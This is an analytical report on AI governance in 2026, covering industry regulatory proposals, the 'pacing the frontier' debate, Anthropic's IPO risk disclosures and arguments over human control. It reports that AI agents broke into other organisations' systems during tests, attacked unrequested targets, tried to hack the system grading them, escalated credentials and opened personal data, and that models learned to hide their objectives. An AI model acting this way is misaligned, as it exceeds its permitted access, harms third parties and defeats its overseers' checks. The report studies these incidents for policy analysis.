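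### Hassabis, Altman and OpenAI's rival plan

Demis Hassabis expected powerful AI somewhat later than Amodei did. At Davos in January, he gave about even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, and said a slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. In New Delhi in February, Altman said early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He repeated OpenAI's 2023 suggestion that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The views the three men expressed in their speeches were closer than they had been in 2025.

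Their companies' proposals differed more. OpenAI published its federal framework eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's detailed commentary on OpenAI's plan, found that it specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the tests, the thresholds or the organisations that would do the assessing. The commentary also noted that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment.

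Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and then only on the specific matters the federal law covered. On this point OpenAI's plan, unlike Anthropic's, fits the older pattern of companies seeking a federal law to escape state ones.

### The government blocks Anthropic's models

On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

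Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users from its most powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic said officials had acted after learning of a way around these safeguards. It considered the weakness narrow and said the same technique would work on competitors' models that faced no such order. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

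Some critics thought Amodei had brought this on himself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, blaming Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who said that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it.

Anthropic replied that it did want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It had already included safeguards against arbitrary decisions in the framework it published two days earlier. Still, the company was judging how serious a fault in its own product was. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary federal oversight, so no independent body had clear authority to settle the disagreement. The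 episode supports Amodei's proposed testing law more than it undermines it. Anthropic restored access at the end of June, after two weeks of work with the government, according to Fortune (2026).

Others saw commercial motives. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The company had a lot to gain from looking powerful, because investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it had confidentially filed to go public. Amodei rejected the idea that AI needed better marketing. He wrote in June that people worried because the risks were real, and that their concern was democratic accountability "working as it should".

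The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than either side's rhetoric. In his January essay, Amodei had called domestic mass surveillance by AI a line that democracies must not cross. Anthropic then refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A company interested only in sales would probably have signed. But Amodei had pointed out in January that Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold during a year of publicly disagreeing with the government, so those disagreements had not obviously hurt its business.

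## July to September 2026: escaped AI agents and the first calls to slow down

When Dario Amodei asked for compulsory testing in June 2026, his main evidence was a model that could help people attack computers. He expected serious loss of control to come later. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems on their own. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said they agreed that the industry should slow down.

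### How the companies described the break-ins

OpenAI reported the first incident, in which its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a start-up that runs a website where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI called this a "significant security incident" and said that several models had taken part, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" one still in internal testing. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had hacked into three other organisations during tests. In early August Meta reported that a model had found ways around another company's security.

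OpenAI called the event a "security incident", an ordinary term for any breach, including one by a human thief. The term was accurate and did not trivialize the event, but it did not convey the unusual fact that no person had chosen the target. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "went rogue". In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. A reader who saw only OpenAI's term would picture a much more familiar event and, if Slovic's findings about familiar hazards apply here, would be less alarmed.

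Some observers pointed out that the OpenAI and Anthropic tests ran with some guardrails switched off. The break-ins therefore show what these models may attempt when safeguards fail, which a regulator would need to know, but not how often a product with all its safeguards would break in.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in is less impressive because Hugging Face could have announced it first. Anthropic and Meta came forward only after OpenAI had, perhaps because the case made them check their own tests, or because it made staying silent riskier. Still, METR published an outside investigation of the break-in before the end of August, far sooner than the Atomic Energy Commission released its worst accident estimates.

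### Spreading AI or containing it

Another shock came in July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed at the level of the leading American models and its makers released it with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, change and run it. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw their copies the way a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

The industry's leaders disagreed about whether such openness made people safer. On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models gave American developers and security teams more tools, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models. On 27 July Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. He did not ask for a general ban on open-weight models.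 The next day Mark Zuckerberg argued, much as he had a year earlier, that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would protect against a future run by a handful of companies and governments.

Amodei's tests would bind American developers but could not stop a Chinese lab from publishing an untested model, so much of his plan depended on chip controls. Zuckerberg's remedy could protect people from a monopoly, but it would make things worse if the danger was an agent that broke into systems by itself. Meta's disclosure a week later showed that an agent could do this. Open models help both defenders and attackers, and we can't tell from either man's principle which side gains more.

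David Sacks, who now co-chaired the President's council of science and technology advisers, thought Anthropic simply didn't want competition. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him saying that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He pointed out that American start-ups had already built products on an earlier Kimi model, using their own computers and sending no data to China. That is a good answer to worries about spying, but it doesn't address what the model might do.

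Also on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes its main request, that the US government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The petition did not say when those tools should be used, but unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it named a remedy and a decision-maker.

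"Pace" also sounds milder than "pause", and supporters insisted on the difference. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. On that reading, the petition would allow AI progress that most people would still call extremely fast.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. According to Axios, he had also discussed such tools with the White House and wanted governments, not companies, to control them. Yet OpenAI had also signed the letter in favour of open models. The two positions are consistent if open models stay well behind the frontier, but Kimi K3 had just shown that they might not.

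### OpenAI stops training for two weeks

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and was introducing new security measures, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the pause covered only parts of the company's work on its most advanced models.

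Like the biologists before Asilomar, OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of its work, but only briefly. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, two weeks without any progress would leave those tasks only about 8 per cent shorter than they would have been. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to "the AGI era".

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI would have to show that it could control the model, monitor it and make it follow people's intentions. This is a stricter promise than anything Altman offered senators in 2025, when he wanted industry to work out standards first. But unless an outsider judges the safety case, the company that wants to release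 the model also decides whether its own case is convincing.

### Warnings from inside the labs

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same day, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned separately that AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control.

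Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

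Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he was right, people at AI companies understate their fears in public, whereas critics of hype suspect them of exaggerating. This is only one former employee's account, but Hubinger's figure gives it some support. In January Amodei had called the odds good without giving a number.

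### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". Now he wrote that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and argued roughly as follows:

1. Since about the summer, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.
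2. In the Hugging Face case, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.
3. In six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group might take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

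The third step is the most alarming, and Amodei presented it as a worry, without a calculation. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported within hours that rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months". That phrase fairly summarizes the early end of Amodei's range but leaves out the later end and his uncertainty.

Amodei wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable about research but weaker about politics, because governments could have used a pause to write laws and set up testing. Amodei himself listed time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down in 2026, and he had told senators in 2023 that a substantial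 slowdown might be necessary.

He was careful to say that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". He proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
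- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. Evaluators may find reasons to slow down, but having them in place doesn't itself slow development. The second step would slow it, though Amodei noted that some forms of coordination raised legal problems and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

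### Who watches the evaluators

The first step would still be a real improvement on the disclosure laws Amodei had supported in January, because evaluators with desks in the building could see what the company left out of its reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

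Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the evaluators would be much of a check. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf pointed out that governments require bank supervisors and back them with large fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies or their investors did, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers around them earned, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf thought the arrangement looked less like bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

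Karpf went too far in suggesting that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. But until a government does so, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR later disagreed publicly with parts of Anthropic's August risk report, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have done. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, which shows that the public does not get to see everything evaluators see.

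### How much time a lead over China can buy

Amodei argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei thought Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he thought, China could dominate democracies militarily.

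An invented example shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs carry on as before. After 16 months the Americans have lost their lead and made eight months' progress. That progress would have taken eight months at full speed, so they have gained eight months. At a quarter of full speed the lead disappears in less than 11 months, but the gain is still eight months. However the labs spread out the slowdown, the time they gain before the Chinese labs catch up equals the lead they started with.

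Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but the American lead was probably shorter than that if a Chinese model had already reached frontier-level performance in July, as Axios reported. This may be too pessimistic. If Chinese labs partly copy American models, as Amodei's complaints about distillation imply, they will also slow down when American labs do. If they advance independently, gaining a year or two would depend on tighter chip controls or an agreement with China, and Anthropic could not bring about either by itself.

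Amodei's view of China had changed little since 2025. After DeepSeek released its models early that year, he wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important", according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic maintained that democracies must lead in AI. In September 2026 he still held that view, but he made agreement with authoritarian governments one of his three steps.

Bauschard accepted that America couldn't simply stop while China continued, but asked what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model alone doesn't produce drones, which also need factories, minerals and trained people. Bauschard also thought Amodei contradicted himself by fearing AI would escape human control while assuming it would obey the Chinese state. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei also named alignment failures in Chinese projects as a danger. Amodei's claim that American companies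 were carefully preventing such failures is harder to defend, since he had just cited one at OpenAI as a main reason for slowing down.

Bauschard's most serious worry was that a race might cause the conflict it was supposed to prevent. If Beijing believed America was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before that happened. This is a reason to seek an agreement early, before either side thinks it is about to lose.

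### Agreement, and two speeches at the United Nations

Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours of Amodei's essay, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Parekh reported in *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) that Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Jensen Huang had objected to a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

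On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, as did Clément Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. According to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026), Altman and Amodei warned about biological weapons, concentrated power and systems that could escape human oversight.

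| Question | Amodei's essay, 12 September | Altman's UN speech, 23 September | Main change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | AI that escapes control, with a possible takeover of the internet | Concentrated power, loss of human control and misuse | Altman had stressed losing America's lead, and Amodei the loss of jobs |
| What causes it? | AI that speeds up AI research, and commercial competition | AI that develops faster than institutions | Altman had blamed scarce chips, scarce energy and bad regulation |
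| Whom does the speaker hold responsible? | Every frontier lab, including his own | Labs for their own pace, governments for common rules | Altman had blamed nobody |
| What remedy? | Embedded evaluators, agreed limits on pace, talks with China | International standards and shared incident reports | Amodei had asked mainly for published tests, and Altman for light federal rules |
| How fast will change come? | Possible disaster in 6 to 12 months | Fast enough to need "extreme care" now | Altman had said it would feel manageable |
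| Who should decide? | Labs and evaluators at first, then governments | Governments accountable to their people | Altman had wanted industry to lead on standards |

Altman's answers changed more than Amodei's. In May 2025 he had told senators that the country did not need a federal agency to set standards, but now he wanted international standards. In "The Gentle Singularity" he had used the industrial revolution to show how well people adapt to new kinds of work. At the UN he used it as a warning, saying AI could bring either a renaissance or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray".

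But the speech committed OpenAI to little. Altman asked for rules from a body in which the United States has a veto, the day after President Trump told the General Assembly that America "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, the New York legislator, warning that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The bills OpenAI supports and the releases it delays will therefore be better evidence of whether Altman has changed his mind.

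Both men said they would slow down if they saw a threat, and Amodei used the occasion to say that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best safety record. Both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace. This did not break any promise, because Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting, but it shows how little the companies had committed to. Neither had published a limit on its rate of progress, so outsiders could not tell whether it had slowed down.

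### "You don't need permission"

The White House did not want to help. In September Trump announced an "AI Force" while continuing to call fears about AI a "hoax", according to an ABC News headline. He told the UN that AI was bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not "stifle growth", though he also promised to be very careful. TechRadar quoted Vice-President JD Vance as saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". Senator Durbin had made a similar remark in 2023, but he was much more willing to regulate them.

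Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought the law should make companies pay for harm their products caused, without requiring them to get approval first. He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

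Sacks was right that no law forced a company to keep racing. Altman agreed to some extent, telling the Security Council that OpenAI could slow down, and OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks. But a longer delay could let rivals overtake the company that stops. Anthropic had said that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted from another newsletter in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, yet keep going because it fears being the only one to stop. A joint limit would solve this, but the companies might well need the government's permission to agree on one. Sacks's preference for liability has the same weakness as Anthropic's 2024 proposal, because nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters.

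Other critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that slowing down would help China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan a way for American companies to keep their dominance. The two objections can't both be right about a slowdown that binds only American labs, because it would reduce their dominance. Global Times's suspicion makes more sense if the limits would also bind China, or if they come with tighter chip controls.

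Some critics thought Amodei had asked for much too little. Lifland (2026) replied to Amodei's November follow-up essay with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. America would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could. Lifland believed making superintelligence safe would take many years, so an extra year or two would not be enough. An immediate pause might also convince China that America was serious. But if American labs stopped completely with an eight-month lead and Chinese labs kept their old pace, negotiators would have only eight months to reach an agreement before China caught up.

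## November 2026: what was said to investors and what was said to the public

Anthropic invited the public to buy its shares six weeks after Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies had to slow down. It had sent a confidential draft of its plans to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). It published the full document on 26 October, and its shares began trading in the second half of November. Anyone could then compare what Amodei had told the public about catastrophe with what his company told investors.

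### Why lawyers list every danger

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. In it, the company describes its business, its finances and who controls it, and lists the "risk factors" that could cost investors money. If the company leaves out an important danger and the shares then fall, investors can sue. Lawyers therefore list almost everything that might go wrong, often in wording they have used for other companies.

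A company loses very little by listing a remote danger, so the listing doesn't show that its managers expect it. Specific facts, such as how many times a model broke into somebody's computers, are better evidence, because the company could be sued over a false figure. But no official vouches for these facts. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

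Lawyers had no standard wording for warning investors about human extinction. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* jokingly drafted some for Anthropic and OpenAI, offering "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". The State of AI, a trade publication, argued that if Anthropic played down the danger, Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the chance of extinction would contradict its filing. It expected the lawyers to describe catastrophe in terms of more familiar business risks.

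### What Anthropic told investors

That prediction was half right. Anthropic wrote plainly that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own people shared this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But it also described the risk in business terms. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that AI might develop too fast for the company's safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

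The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing from SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and called its warnings the wildest in the history of share listings. Length is a poor measure of candour, though, because many of those pages cover ordinary subjects such as debt and keeping staff.

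On loss of control, Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company might become less able to measure how well they were aligned. It also said the models might work too fast for human reviewers to follow.

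Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, one more than it had announced in the summer. In one case a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

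The company told investors that attackers had already used AI to find software weaknesses and write malicious code, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst case. That doubt undermines the argument for relying on liability, which Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 and David Sacks had both made.

The most unusual warning was that a badly aligned model could damage the work meant to make its successor safe, because Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

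Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to tell investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI itself. It said the judgement was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic was fairly open about how safety might hurt its business. It wrote that its success depended largely on building the best models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards. It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could seriously damage its reputation however the courts ruled. A federal district court had largely sided with the company in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

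Shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to hurry. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Its commitments to suppliers put more pressure on it. Anthropic had committed about $750 billion to computing, by Mills's account, and some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, so it would lose a lot of money if it held back a product for a year.

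### The filing beside the essays

Mills thought the warnings were extreme, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot". He wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. Mills was comparing the warnings with those of other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with his own beliefs about AI. A comparison with what Amodei told the public gives a more mixed result.

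| Subject | Anthropic to investors | Amodei to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI could act harmfully without human intervention | Agents might take over the internet in 6 to 12 months (September) |
| Break-ins during tests | Four Anthropic models got in, with no sign of goals beyond their tasks | OpenAI's agents were a "fanatically devoted collective" (September) |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold met on expected progress, not observed progress | AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer (September) |
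| Slowing down | Something the whole industry must do, on Mowshowitz's reading | Every lab should slow down (September) |
| Overall danger | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | "Our odds are good" if people act well (January) |

Amodei's September essay was more vivid than the filing and gave dates, while his January essay was more hopeful about the overall odds. According to Nolan, he has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. None of the warnings that Nolan, Ortutay and Mills quote from the filing includes a probability, though investors might have wanted to know the chief executive's estimate.

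The statements in the third row appear to conflict. Amodei told the public that AI was already speeding up its own development drastically, but Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold because of what it expected to happen. Both can be true if even a drastic acceleration falls short of the threshold. Still, readers of the September essay would have thought the change was further along than readers of the amended filing would.

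Mowshowitz found a more serious tension in the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it planned to "close the loop", using its AI to help build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't. In his November essay, Amodei called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its own successors without people understanding what it was doing. The two statements are compatible only if people stay involved somewhere in the loop. Anthropic decides how much involvement to require, and it has a financial reason to require less.

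ExxonMobil's advertisements were more reassuring than its internal papers, whereas Amodei's September essay was more alarming than Anthropic's filing. He may have exaggerated, or the lawyers may have toned down the filing. The comparison can't show which, because a prospectus is also a public document that a company writes partly to sell shares. Researchers would still need internal papers to repeat what Supran and Oreskes did. A prospectus from OpenAI would allow the same limited check on Sam Altman's essays.

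### What the world's largest companies acknowledge

Anthropic's disclosures look more unusual beside those of ordinary large companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 companies with the highest stock market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers searched each company's website in early 2026 and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They searched these for keywords about AI and its risks, and a language model coded each matching passage against a list of 24 risks. People then checked the result for every company and every risk. The researchers also emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

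A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant to it, even if it didn't say what it would do about it. By this standard, 32 per cent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimated the share at 62 per cent for the 1,000 largest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70 per cent. These figures imply that about 65 per cent of the companies ranked 101 to 1,000 acknowledged none.

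The companies that acknowledged risks mostly chose familiar ones. Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up over half of all acknowledgements. In a separate survey, 272 experts rated racing between developers, concentrated power and dangerous capabilities among the most severe AI risks, but almost no company mentioned these. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. These two percentages are based on a small number of companies, because few build such models.

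A company that doesn't mention a risk hasn't necessarily ignored it. A mining firm may have little reason to write about misaligned AI, and a bank may manage a danger without describing it to competitors. The researchers also collected most of the documents before the summer's break-ins. And because they chose companies by stock market value, they left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded at the time. But their figures suggest that people who hear about catastrophic risk from AI hear about it from very few firms.

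Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard list of AI risks, and they cite climate reporting as a precedent. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, they cut those emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European companies. Emissions are easier to measure than the chance of losing control of a model, so a similar rule for AI might achieve less.

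### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

During November the leaders also argued about whether people should ever let AI decide important matters for them. Early in the month Altman said that people should always control the future, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026). On 18 November he told the New York Times that control might pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but disagreed about the risks and safeguards.

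A week later, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

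Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it do a task, such as driving a car, was different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

Much of this quarrel came from wording. People could describe a hospital's decision to let AI choose treatments as "surrendering free will", which sounds like the end of human freedom, or as "delegating a task", which sounds like hiring a driver. Amodei's distinction is sensible as far as it goes. Although driving is a life-critical task, a passenger can still choose the destination and sell the car. But many decisions fall between driving a car and governing a country, such as which prisoners to release or which safety experiments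 to run.

The filing is better evidence on this subject than anyone's stated principles. In it, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its safety research and might outpace the people reviewing them. OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" in September. Both companies were already giving AI some control of their work for ordinary commercial reasons, while their leaders agreed in public that people should keep that control.

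### Two texts on 30 November

On November 30, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, and Altman and Brockman published "People must remain in control of the future". All three wanted limits on AI progress, but the two pieces described different dangers.

| Question | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | AI that builds its own successors; cyber attacks and biological weapons | Superintelligence too far beyond people for them to control |
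| What causes it? | Careless choices in building and governing AI | The gap in ability itself, and competition that punishes caution |
| Whom does the speaker hold responsible? | Developers, and the societies that govern them | Every frontier lab |
| What remedy? | A federal law with five elements, including a waiting period | Shared limits, with proof of safeguards before each step |
| How fast will change come? | AI may be able to build its successors unaided "in the near future" | No date |
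| Who should decide? | Congress and a qualified agency, with states free to go further | Labs agree on standards, and "society" decides how far to go |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a common view of AI risk, which he compared to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argued that the risks depend on what people do, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He still thought a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

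Amodei also defended the company's reason for existing, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admitted that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the recruiting story but objected that Amodei had asserted without argument that good management would make the risks small. He reasoned that if even the best lab's precautions are inadequate, bringing other labs up to its level does little to justify a faster race.

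Amodei wanted any law to cover five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic had already begun to have evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei noted that a White House accord had recommended that the rest of the industry take similar steps.

Amodei's position on state regulation had changed again. He and Anthropic had earlier accepted some federal preemption of state laws, but now he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to rely mostly on liability, but he now rejected the idea that liability alone could ensure safety. This change is harder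 to explain than his other changes as an attempt to get easy rules, because Anthropic would face federal rules, state rules and lawsuits together.

### Six weeks, and then 14 days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the model had slipped to January and that more than 100 staff had moved to safety work.

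Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. This goes further than what Mowshowitz thought the company had told investors a month earlier, when it seemed willing to slow down only if everyone else did too. But outsiders can't easily verify the delay, because they never knew the original schedule.

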